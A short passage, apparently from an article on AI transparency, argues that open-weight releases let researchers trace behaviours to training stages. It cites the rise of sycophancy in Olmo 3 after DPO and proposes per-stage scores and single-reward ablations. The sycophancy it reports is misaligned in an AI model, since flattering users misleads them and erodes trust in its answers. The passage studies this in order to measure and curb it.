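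Open models make it easier to trace a behavior to a training stage. Researchers could link the rise in Olmo 3's sycophancy to DPO because its developers released versions from successive training stages. Companies that keep their weights private could still publish calibration and sycophancy scores for each stage, measured on the same questions. To isolate a reward's effect from the rest of a stage, they would also need to train a second version with only that reward changed.
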